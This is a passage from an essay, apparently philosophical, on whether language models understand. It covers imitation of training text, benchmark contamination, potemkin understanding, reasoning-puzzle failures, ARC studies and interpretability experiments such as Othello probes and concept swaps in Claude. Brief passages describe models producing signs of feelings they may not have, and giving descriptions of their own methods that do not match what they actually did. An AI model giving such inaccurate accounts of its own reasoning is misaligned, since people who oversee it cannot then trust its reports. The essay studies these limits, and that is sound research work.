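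The comparison works for magicians because sleight of hand is by definition not magic, but no agreed definition of understanding rules out achieving it through arithmetic. Feser therefore needs something like Searle's premise that form is not sufficient for content, and his argument is only as strong as that premise. He also says that programs show that they lack understanding when someone gets them to make a mistake, while improvements only make the simulation more convincing. But as with Searle's argument, the mistakes can't be evidence for his view, because no success could count as evidence against it.

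### When imitation is a good explanation

One more specific reason to treat a machine's behaviour as weaker evidence, which does not depend on Searle's premise, is that language models learn from human writing, much of which expresses understanding. A model that writes a letter of condolence can draw on the many such letters people have published, so we would expect a moving letter from a good imitator as well as from a model that understood grief. The same letter would be better evidence of understanding if it came from a child who had never read a letter of condolence.

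A system that imitates the written record should also reproduce its gaps. In the Leiter Reports discussion *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, the legal philosopher Brian Leiter says that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He explains that judges' written opinions give the relevant facts and legal doctrines but leave out other factors that sometimes decide a case, such as views on social policy. The models can learn only from what the judges wrote. This supports the idea that the models are following the text, but it is weak evidence that they don't understand law, because law students decide cases the same way and everyone accepts that they understand some law.

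A language model may do well on a published test because it has memorised the answers. Grzankowski and colleagues imagine a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests, perhaps because the tutor has been reusing questions and the student remembers the answers. Outsiders often can't check for this in a language model, because developers rarely disclose their training data. New questions help, but it is unclear how different they have to be, and changing the names in an old story is hardly enough. Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that developers increasingly train models on the benchmarks themselves or on artificial data that closely resembles them.

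Familiarity with a test doesn't justify ignoring a pass altogether, since people practise for exams too. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) point out that critics who complain of memorisation often provide no evidence of how much a model relies on it.

Developers also train models to give answers that people rate highly. Someone who describes a terrible day may prefer a reply that begins "I understand how hard that must be", so this training could make such replies common whether or not the model understands anything about terrible days. Raters may also reward a confident explanation that they can't check, but a rater who knows algebra will mark down a wrong solution however well it reads. The same training also gives us some reason to expect models to understand people. Grzankowski and colleagues think it particularly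 plausible that a model learns to represent people's mental states when its rewards depend on an estimate of what people prefer.

The case for treating behaviour as weaker evidence in a machine is strongest when a model describes its own mind. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch raised this difficulty about feelings, and call it the gaming problem. A system that has learned from a vast amount of human writing can produce the signs by which we recognise feelings, whether or not it has any, and without intending to deceive anyone. For example, a model might say that it is afraid of the dark because many people have written that they are.

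Grzankowski and colleagues reject most attempts to explain away a model's behaviour, but they make an exception for reports of conscious experience, because similar reports in the training text plausibly explain the model's reports completely. The training text can explain a model's saying "Oh, now I see why that works" in much the same way, so the remark is hardly any evidence that the model understands. It is some evidence when a pupil says it, although pupils may also say it just to get out of class. Denials of consciousness are no more informative. One contributor to Leiter Reports says that developers have specifically trained models to deny being conscious, so the denial isn't evidence either way.

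### What the facts about training leave open

A sceptic might conclude from these cases that nothing a language model does is evidence of understanding, because its training explains everything it does. Grzankowski and colleagues distinguish two arguments for this conclusion. The superfluity argument is that training explains the behaviour so well that there is no need to mention understanding. The exclusion argument is that a model's history rules out understanding as an explanation.

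The superfluity argument works only if the explanation from training is an alternative to the explanation from understanding, and a better one. Often the two are compatible. Predicting what comes after "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, and finishing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logical one, so a system could become good at prediction partly by learning arithmetic and logic. Hussain and colleagues joke that humans are "just" next-child producers. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, and that simple objective produced complex creatures. The *Nature* comment argues more broadly that people, too, have to find structure in correlations, a claim that the blog post *To what extent is it true that "All intelligence, human or artificial..."* quotes in its title.

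The explanation from training may also be worse, because it predicts so little. In a Sally-Anne task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the model has to say where Sally will look for it. If a model answers correctly because it can reason about beliefs, we should expect it to do well on other tasks about what people believe. The explanation that it predicts the next token would fit equally well if the model failed all of those tasks.

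Grzankowski and colleagues take their example of the exclusion argument from the "stochastic parrots" paper, which says that a model's training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. They reply that a model might still learn to represent people's intentions from text and ratings, and that it is very hard to show that it hasn't. No one has established that understanding requires a particular history, either. They conclude that we may cautiously attribute beliefs and knowledge, in a fairly undemanding sense, to language models, but should be more careful about consciousness.

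These replies refute the claim that training proves the models understand nothing. But there is still a case for giving the models' behaviour less weight as evidence, because one explanation can weaken the evidence for another even when both could be true. Suppose a pupil had the answer sheet in her bag during an algebra exam. She might still understand algebra perfectly, but her full marks are now much weaker evidence that she does, since she could have got them either way. Likewise, a sceptic about a model only has to show that its training would probably have produced the behaviour without understanding. The sceptic can show this by pointing out that the training text included the exam and its answers, but not just by pointing out that developers trained the model to predict text.

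### Behaviour that keeps its weight

Imitation explains a behaviour well if the training text contained something close enough to copy, or if the model only had to make a good impression. Other behaviour is stronger evidence of understanding. Suppose Ruth invents a card game with odd rules, explains it to a model, plays a few rounds, asks why a certain move would be illegal and then changes a rule. The training text described many card games, which helps the model, as having played many would help a person. But it can't have described this one, and Ruth can check the model's moves against the rules, however persuasive its explanations are. Working software is good evidence for a similar reason, unless programmers have already published solutions to the task.

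Solving new mathematical problems should also keep much of its weight as evidence of understanding when a machine does it. A contributor to Leiter Reports argues that gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad is very hard to explain as mere text completion. The models that achieved it had trained on large numbers of problems with answers that a computer could verify, and they had to prove things that were new to them.

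Quattrociocchi and colleagues are less impressed by the proofs models have found for some of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems. They say some of these problems were obscure rather than deep, and the models mainly searched quickly through known techniques and recombined them. Another contributor to Leiter Reports quotes researchers who found that AI-assisted solutions to four Erdős problems, at first announced as new, repeated published work.

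Some of these objections are stronger than others. A model's proof is poor evidence of understanding if the model had read the published solution, but a published solution it had not read does not weaken the evidence. The objection that the model recombined known techniques is weaker, because choosing which techniques to combine is a large part of what mathematicians do. The objection about search depends on how many attempts the model made. If it wrote 10,000 proofs and a program such as Lean picked out the only correct one, its success is much weaker evidence of understanding than a correct proof at the first attempt.

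Conversation can also remain good evidence of understanding, depending on the questions. A few minutes of small talk is weaker evidence because it resembles what a model has read and what raters like. In an oral examination like the one Turing imagined, the examiner can base each question on the last answer. An imitator could prepare for some of these questions, but the longer the examiner continues, the less likely it is that the training text contained the answers.

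## What success and failure on tests show

Cognitive scientists describe misleading test results with a distinction that Noam Chomsky drew in 1965 between competence, which is an underlying capacity, and performance, which is what somebody does on a particular occasion. A pupil who has memorised the answers can perform well in algebra without the competence, though an oral examiner who keeps asking new questions will probably notice. The same examiner may fail a pupil who understands algebra but is too nervous to speak.

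Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, reword the distinction between performance and competence so that it applies to machines without assuming that they know anything. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Whether a system counts as competent then depends largely on which conditions count as ideal. For a pupil, they could include pen and paper, which help her show her own ability, but not an answer sheet, which gives her someone else's work.

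A tester has to work out when a score reflects competence, whether competence constitutes understanding or is only a sign of it.

### The robustness strategy

Grzankowski and colleagues give the name "robustness strategy" to a common way of arguing from a model's failures:

1. If a model has a capacity, it should perform robustly on any type of task for which that capacity suffices.
2. The model fails at some task of that type.
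3. So we should lower our credence that the model has the capacity, because the capacity is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

The word "suffices" in the first premise is easy to overlook. Language models became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". A model could make this mistake even if it can count, because it may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters inside them. Some people nonetheless concluded that models couldn't count. Grzankowski and colleagues compare the lack of access to a problem of perception. Someone who had only ever heard the word spoken might also give the wrong number, however well they could count. The mistake does show that the model hadn't learned how its tokens are spelled, or didn't use what it had learned. A tester could find out whether counting was the problem by putting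 a space between the letters, so that the model receives them separately.

Even when a capacity does suffice, those who have it don't always use it. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and his injured son is taken to hospital, where the surgeon says, "I can't operate, because that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the riddle had been changed so that the mother died in the crash. This doesn't prove that they were only reciting, because people who can reason make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people often say two, although they know that it was Noah's Ark. So the first premise is true only if it means that a capable model will usually succeed.

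The second premise is more than a report of what happened, because the tester has to decide which tasks are of the right type. Writing a sonnet, for example, may be the wrong test of whether someone understands sonnets, since many good critics can't write one. Grzankowski and colleagues raise the same difficulty about belief. People tend to feel uncomfortable when they meet evidence against something they believe. If that discomfort is part of what a belief is, a model without it has no beliefs, but on a very loose definition even a chess computer has some.

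A model's failure on a test should lower our credence that it has a capacity whenever failure is less probable with the capacity than without it. The size of the reduction depends on the ratio of those two probabilities. If capable systems would make a certain mistake 5% of the time and incapable ones 50% of the time, the mistake should cut the odds that the model has the capacity to a tenth of what they were. If capable systems would make it 40% of the time, the odds should fall by only a fifth. The model's successes also still need to be explained. If a model has proved new theorems but miscounts the r's in "strawberry", anyone who denies that it can reason has to explain how else it found the proofs.

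### Anthropocentric bias

Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models apply the distinction between performance and competence almost entirely in one direction. These researchers suspect that a model got a good score through some trick, but they accept a bad score as showing a lack of competence. Unless the difference can be justified, Millière and Rathkopf regard it as anthropocentric bias, which is judging models by human standards without good reason.

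A failure doesn't always show a lack of competence, and assuming that it does is one form of the bias. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested models on pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". Models often did better when the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences than when they asked the models which sentence was better. Answering the question also requires a model to make and report a judgement about grammar, which is a separate skill.

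A model may also need more time to answer correctly. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can refine its internal state repeatedly before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about somebody who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few rounds of refinement it favoured "jars", but after more rounds, with no retraining, it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

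The other form of the bias is to assume that a model lacks real competence if it solves a problem differently from people. A model might add numbers by a method no person uses, but if the method works for any two numbers, the model can add. Millière and Rathkopf don't extend this defence to a table of memorised sums, which would have the same gaps as LOOK-UP.

These are good warnings, but an enthusiast could use the first to excuse any failure. Models matched people on puzzles of the form "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" but did worse when researchers shuffled the order of the alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell took this as evidence that the models had no general capacity for analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version required counting positions in the new alphabet, which models did badly without a program to help them. This reply is more than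 an excuse because it leads to a testable prediction that models able to use such a program should do well again.

Treating successes and failures differently can also be reasonable. Teachers check more carefully for cheating when pupils take an exam at home, and a language model has read far more answers than any pupil. The charge of bias applies to people who have no such reason, or who apply it even to tests with new questions.

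### Defining a concept without being able to use it

A teacher who hears a pupil define a haiku correctly usually assumes that the pupil would recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, set out what makes this assumption safe. They represent an interpretation of a concept as a function f, which gives each possible example a 1 if it is valid and a 0 if it isn't. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F is the set of all the interpretations, right or wrong, that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions, S, such that

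if f is in F, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

Short exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few, predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Keystone questions are chosen to catch all of these misunderstandings, so a person who answers every one correctly must understand the concept. But a model might misunderstand haikus in a way that no person does, and could then answer every keystone question correctly and still go wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of Russian legend.

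"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example of it and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. They also misjudged whether an example fit the concept slightly more than a quarter of the time. The paper gives this failure rate as 55% because it scales the rate so that guessing would score 100%. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

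Mancoridis and colleagues also had models produce an example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judge whether the example fit the concept. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 0.04. Yet R1 misapplied concepts about as often as the other models did. Its mistakes may have been stable misconceptions, which would make them more like a person's mistakes.

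These results show that a correct definition from one of these models was poor evidence that it could use the concept. It is less clear whether people differ in this respect. Pupils can recite definitions they can't apply, and Mancoridis and colleagues admit that we might not trust a student who could only define the quadratic formula. They therefore tried adding questions about examples to the keystone, which helped only modestly. But a model then had to get ten more questions right to count as understanding the concept, and a student who was right 90% of the time would manage that in only 35% of attempts. The researchers also had no human scores for comparison. They judged the tasks fair because they found, among the models' failures, mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make.

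More recent results are mixed. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares models' ability to identify what story characters know or think with their ability to apply this to questions about behaviour. On one benchmark, one of Meta's Llama models identified mental states 99.4% of the time but answered only 27.5% of the applied questions correctly. On a second benchmark, no model's gap exceeded 8.5 percentage points, and on a third, one model was better at applying than at identifying. The gap was also partly recoverable, so some of these failures may not reflect a lack of competence.

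### When long puzzles defeat a model

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), reported the most widely discussed failure of reasoning models. It tested them on puzzles that can be made harder without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The other puzzles involved swapping checkers, stacking blocks and taking people across a river.

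Shojaee and colleagues found that models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini did well on small puzzles, but as the puzzles grew, accuracy declined and then collapsed to almost zero. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. When the researchers gave models the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi, so that they only had to follow it, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. The researchers concluded that reasoning models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

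*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replies that the experiment failed to distinguish "reasoning from typing". It argues that some answers were too long for the models to write out, that the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty, and that some of the puzzles were impossible. For instance, the rules of the river-crossing puzzle make it impossible to get six or more pairs across in a boat that holds three. A grader that accepts only a list of moves would give no credit to a model that pointed this out.

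The objection about length is convincing for the largest puzzles, but models were already failing at eight disks, and the 255 moves needed to solve that puzzle don't take much space to write out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed to get three pairs across the river, which takes 11 moves, although it almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that its training data contained few such river puzzles. If so, familiarity may partly explain its success with the disks.

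There is another possible explanation for the collapse. Suppose that a model knows the method but makes each move correctly with probability 0.99. Its chance of getting the whole solution right is

0.99^(2ⁿ − 1)

A system that knows how to solve the Tower of Hanoi but makes a mistake once in a hundred moves has a 73% chance of finishing without a mistake with five disks, 8% with eight and about 0.003% with ten. Its performance would therefore seem to collapse quite suddenly as disks were added, and telling it the method wouldn't help. Many people who understand the puzzle would make mistakes at least that often. But a constant error rate doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong in fewer than 50 moves with twelve disks when it could get through more than 100 with ten.

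All of these models date from early 2025, so the puzzle sizes at which they failed don't establish limits for the models of late 2026. If a newer model fails on a longer puzzle, testers will still need to determine whether it lacked the method or lost track of its steps.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

A correct answer can also be misleading. Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a collection of 480 easier puzzles of this kind, built around concepts such as "inside and outside". GPT-4 solved only 25% of them, according to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023).

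Two years later, OpenAI's o3 solved about 76%, slightly more than the 73% people solved at the first attempt. To find out how, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), including Melanie Mitchell, asked o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to state the rule as well as produce the grid in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They then sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that were wrong.

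In one puzzle, the right answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Models receive colours as numbers, and Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This rule gave the right answer, but it would give a different one if the colours were numbered differently. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's.

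When the models received the puzzles as images, the results were reversed. With tools, o3 produced the right grid only 29% of the time but stated the intended rule 40% of the time. Judging o3 by its grids alone would have overestimated its grasp of the rules in text and underestimated it in images.

The comparison with people is imperfect. The team couldn't classify about 19% of the rules people gave for correct grids. People also saw coloured pictures, and might have noticed patterns in the numbers if they had been given those instead. A model's stated rule may also not be the one it used, although the grids matched the stated rules in over 90% of the cases the team checked.

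Millière and Rathkopf might ask whether it is chauvinistic to fault a rule for being unlike a human one. Beger and colleagues don't call the unintended rules incorrect, because they fit the examples. The better objection to Claude's rule, which would apply equally to a person's, is that it depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers and so won't carry over to other versions of the same puzzle.

The 2025 study covered three models that are now old. A follow-up, *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), tested five newer ones, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 400 public ARC puzzles. Each model had to solve the puzzle in the usual way and also do five extra tests: write a program for the rule, judge whether five pairs of grids followed it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting one. GPT, Gemini and Claude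 got 84–89% of the ordinary solutions right, but Gemini passed all five extra tests on only 58% of the puzzles, and Claude on 38%. On 50 new handmade puzzles, no model passed all five on more than 8%.

Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model with an independent 90% chance of passing each of five tests would pass them all only 59% of the time. The researchers ran most of the models at a low reasoning setting and did not have a group of people take the five tests. When a model's program was right and another of its answers was wrong, the researchers report that the two agreed only 21% of the time, which they take as direct evidence of potemkin understanding. But a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer, so this result is less striking than it sounds. The more relevant measure is how often a model that has written a correct program then answers wrongly.

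Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, made 1,600 new ConceptARC-style puzzles, each with ten test grids, and tested only models that anyone can download. The best of these got 63% of the grids right, but even the best model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. A model with an independent 63% chance on each grid would get all ten right only about 1% of the time, so the successes were clustered, as we would expect if models had found a dependable rule for some puzzles and not for others. Neither follow-up tested GPT-6 Astra.

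### What makes a test discriminating

Suppose, with invented figures, that models define a concept correctly 98% of the time if they understand it and 90% of the time if they don't. A correct definition then has a likelihood ratio of 0.98 / 0.90, or about 1.09, so it is almost no evidence of understanding. Now suppose the tester also asks for ten judgements about new examples, and 70% of models that understand the concept pass the whole test, compared with 5% of those that don't. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.70 / 0.05, or 14. A fail has a ratio of 0.30 / 0.95, or about 0.32, so it is much weaker evidence against understanding than a pass is for it. Making a test harder in this way makes a pass stronger evidence, but a fail becomes informative only if the tester also removes the other reasons a capable system might go wrong.

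Using new test items rules out memorised answers, and a program can generate as many fresh versions of a puzzle as a tester needs. Beger, Yi and Mitchell took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five of their extra tests and gave it ten new sets of tests for each. It failed at least one set on 15 of the 20, so a single perfect result had overstated its reliability.

Counterfactual variants change one feature of a problem to test whether the answer changes as it should. The answer to the surgeon riddle should change if the mother dies instead of the father, while the rule in a grid puzzle should stay the same if someone renumbers the colours. A system that relies on a shortcut will often fail one of these tests. But a variant can also add a new demand. Analogy problems that use a shuffled alphabet can also require counting, in which case they no longer test analogy alone.

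*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) points out that we can judge somebody's competence without waiting for a track record, by asking them to explain the principle, consider a counterfactual or deal with a hard case. An explanation alone is weaker evidence from a language model, which has read so many of them. The evidence is better if the model also acts in line with its explanation. There is also some evidence that varying the task exposes more failures with the same number of questions. On GPT-5.4's 20 puzzles, five different uses of a rule exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% when one kind of use was repeated five times. This is a small difference in one model.

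Mistakes can be informative even when the score is low. A pupil whose haikus all have eight syllables in the second line instead of seven has one false belief and probably understands the rest. Mistakes that become more common as a solution gets longer suggest slips. If a model does well on familiar puzzles but fails on shorter, unfamiliar ones, it is more likely that the model memorised the familiar ones.

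Comparing language models with people is fair only if both take the test under similar conditions. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people did better than models at making verbs agree with their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had been given only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, they did as well as people or better, including on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been given.

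## What looking inside a model can show

Tests from the outside can leave it unclear whether a model has found a dependable rule or a shortcut. A tester with the sealed box that holds LOOK-UP or EQUATION could settle the matter by opening it and seeing whether it contains a table or a formula. A language model is much harder to read because it consists of billions of weights that nobody wrote or labelled. Researchers have to find out by experiment what its internal activity represents.

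Evidence about a model comes at three levels: how the model behaves, what its internal activity encodes, and what that activity causes. Encoding and causing are easy to confuse, but a model's activity can encode information that the model doesn't use. Similarly, a tree's rings encode past droughts, and a scientist can read them, but the tree doesn't use the record.

### Probes and interventions

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers. A probe is a small, separate program that learns to read some property off these numbers. The simplest type, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, with one total for each possible answer:

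p = softmax(Wx)

Here x is the list of numbers, W holds the weights, and softmax turns the totals into probabilities. Researchers train the probe on cases where they know the answer and then test it on new ones.

If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the model may not be using it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes two ways a probe could mislead someone studying a network that predicts moves in a board game. The network's activity might preserve only the list of moves so far, while the probe learns the rules during its own training and works out the position from that list. Or the activity might contain the position in a form the network doesn't use to choose a move.

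An intervention tests for both. Researchers change the numbers that the probe uses, run the rest of the network, and check whether its output changes to fit the new information. If the network didn't use those numbers to choose its move, the move should stay the same.

### The Othello board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used both methods on a small network that had learned the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Every move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show which colour is on a square.

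The network received only such lists, for example "F5 D6 C3". Nobody told it that there was a board, that F5 was next to F6 or that the players wanted to win. After it was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Another copy, trained on about 112,000 championship games, chose an illegal move 5% of the time.

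To check whether the network had memorised games, the researchers trained a copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. The copy still chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time on games it had never seen.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, only slightly better than on an untrained network. A more flexible, two-layer probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% on an untrained network, which is good evidence that the probe was not simply computing the board state by itself.

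Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so linearly. But *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), a later study of the same network, reports linear representations. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a representation, since the researchers may have looked for it in the wrong terms.

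The last step was to edit the board. Suppose that E5 is black, E6 is white and E7 is empty. Black can play E7, because that traps the white disc on E6. If E6 were black, E7 would trap nothing on that line and might be illegal. To make a change like this inside the network, the researchers adjusted its activity in small steps until the probe reported the altered board:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

L measures how far the probe's output is from the altered board, and α sets the size of each step. The researchers had to repeat the edit in later layers because the network kept bringing in information from earlier moves, which partly undid the change. The network's predicted moves then followed the altered board. Goldstein and Levinstein note that this worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network can't have been recalling a similar game.

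On a model-based account, this is strong evidence that the network understands where the discs are in Othello and which moves their positions allow. It is not evidence that the network understands how to win, which it could hardly have learned from random games. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite research suggesting that the network relies on a collection of rules of thumb as well as on its representation of the board. They doubt that Othello, whose rules work rather like a grammar, can show whether a network can model physical causes and effects.

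The result holds for more than one network design. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They could match what the models had learned to the board layout with up to 99% accuracy, without using labelled examples for the matching. The learned features were very similar across models.

### The taxi routes

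A network can also score very well without a sound model of its subject. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides, using a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Nearly every turn the networks predicted was possible, and they usually found the shortest route between two intersections. Their internal activity also appeared to encode the taxi's location.

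Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect 4 to show why such checks are too easy to pass. Players drop discs into seven columns, each of which can hold 1,000, until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but its move is legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

They therefore set a stricter standard. A network has recovered the structure of its world if, for every state q and every sequence s that leads to it,

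Lᵐ(s) = Lᵂ(q)

where Lᵂ(q) is the set of all continuations that are really possible from q, and Lᵐ(s) is the set that the network treats as possible after s. A network that is always right about the next step meets this standard automatically. One that is nearly always right may be very far from meeting it, like the random program.

The researchers therefore tested longer continuations. Two rides that end at the same corner should leave the same onward routes open, and two that end at different corners should differ in at least one onward route. The taxi networks did badly. The researchers drew the street map implied by the networks' routes, and it had streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. When the researchers introduced detours, the networks' route-finding broke down.

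These better tests of behaviour used only the networks' output, yet they exposed a fault that reading the internal activity had missed. The reading may still have been correct, since a driver can know which corner they are on without knowing how the streets connect. The impossible map is the researchers' reconstruction and need not exist inside the networks, and a person's sketch of Manhattan would probably have some crooked streets too. The networks' trouble with detours is stronger evidence against understanding, because someone who understood the street plan could cope with a closed road.

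On the same tests, the Othello network trained on random games did well and the one trained on championship games did badly, even though Li and colleagues' probe had recovered the board position from the championship network with only about 9% error. The network trained on random games may have learned the rules better because it was trained on far more games, which included many positions that experts avoid.

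### Concepts, facts and principles

The Othello and taxi networks each do one task, while a language model has to handle almost any subject people write about. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, the philosophers who compared such a model to a jury, sort what researchers have found inside it into three tiers. They think that understanding means seeing connections, and at each tier the model connects more than at the one below.

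**Conceptual understanding** connects the different ways one thing can appear. Its mechanism is a feature, a direction in the space of a layer's possible activity. The further the activity lies in that direction, the more strongly the model represents the thing. Models seem to have more features than neurons, so the features overlap. To separate them, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the activity from a few items drawn from a very large stock. The items often have recognisable meanings, but researchers still dispute how reliably this method finds the features the model uses.

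One such feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the bridge was named, described in another language or shown in a photograph. Its strongest responses were all to that bridge. When researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature can affect what Claude writes, but it is weaker evidence of what the feature does at ordinary strength.

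**State-of-the-world understanding** connects concepts into facts and keeps track of changes. The board inside the Othello network is an example, since it changes with every move. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) is a set of invited responses to a study of Claude. In it, Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, describes how a model recalls a lasting fact. The model has to complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", it combines that word with the preceding "Michael" to form something like a database key. Further processing adds what the model has learned about Jordan, including basketball and Chicago, before the sentence mentions sport. At the end of the sentence, the model retrieves the part it needs.

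**Principled understanding** connects many facts through one rule. Its mechanism is a compact circuit that computes answers instead of storing them. The clearest example comes from small networks trained on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 because five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Goldstein and Levinstein describe networks that first memorised their examples and later switched to a general method, which places the numbers around a circle and adds by moving around it. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. These angles add up to 420°, which is the same position as 60°, where 2 is.

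Beckmann and Queloz report that a network usually becomes simpler, by measures such as minimum description length, when it makes this sort of sudden switch. Freeborn's account would lead us to expect this when a network replaces memorised cases with a model.

The higher tiers do not replace cruder mechanisms. Beckmann and Queloz find that language models also reproduce passages from their training text, rely on common word sequences and exploit shallow correlations, and that all these mechanisms run in parallel. Finding a good circuit for addition in a model therefore doesn't prove that the circuit produced a particular sum. Asking the model how it got the sum may not help either. Dehaene and colleagues mention earlier research in which a model's description of how it had added two numbers bore little resemblance to the method it had used.

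### Concepts that a model does not say

Researchers at Anthropic have since run interventions on much larger models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in a layer's activity would affect what the model says now or later:

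J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the activity at the layer, h_final is the activity just before the output, and the average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. Averaging separates a general readiness to output "spider" from effects specific to one sentence. Multiplying the current h by J and then applying the model's usual final step gives a ranked list of words.

For example, the researchers gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" is not in the prompt or the answer, but it ranked high in the middle layers. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions like this, swaps produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

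Swapping the intermediate concept, "spider", took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, "8". This suggests that the model used "spider" to get to the number, and that the swap didn't work simply because the direction for "spider" contains a trace of "8".

The researchers also replaced "France" with "China" in several prompts, and the model's answers about the capital, language and continent changed to match. This is better evidence of a concept than one changed answer, because a single representation affected several kinds of answer. But the swaps were far from reliable, working in 76 of 192 trials across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, and in 101 at double strength.

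Another experiment shows why encoding is not enough. Claude read a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. Swapping this for "French" made Claude name French as the passage's language and give Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, Claude still wrote fluent Spanish. A probe would have found "Spanish" in every case, although that representation affected only some of the tasks. Claude must have used information about the language in some other form to continue the text.

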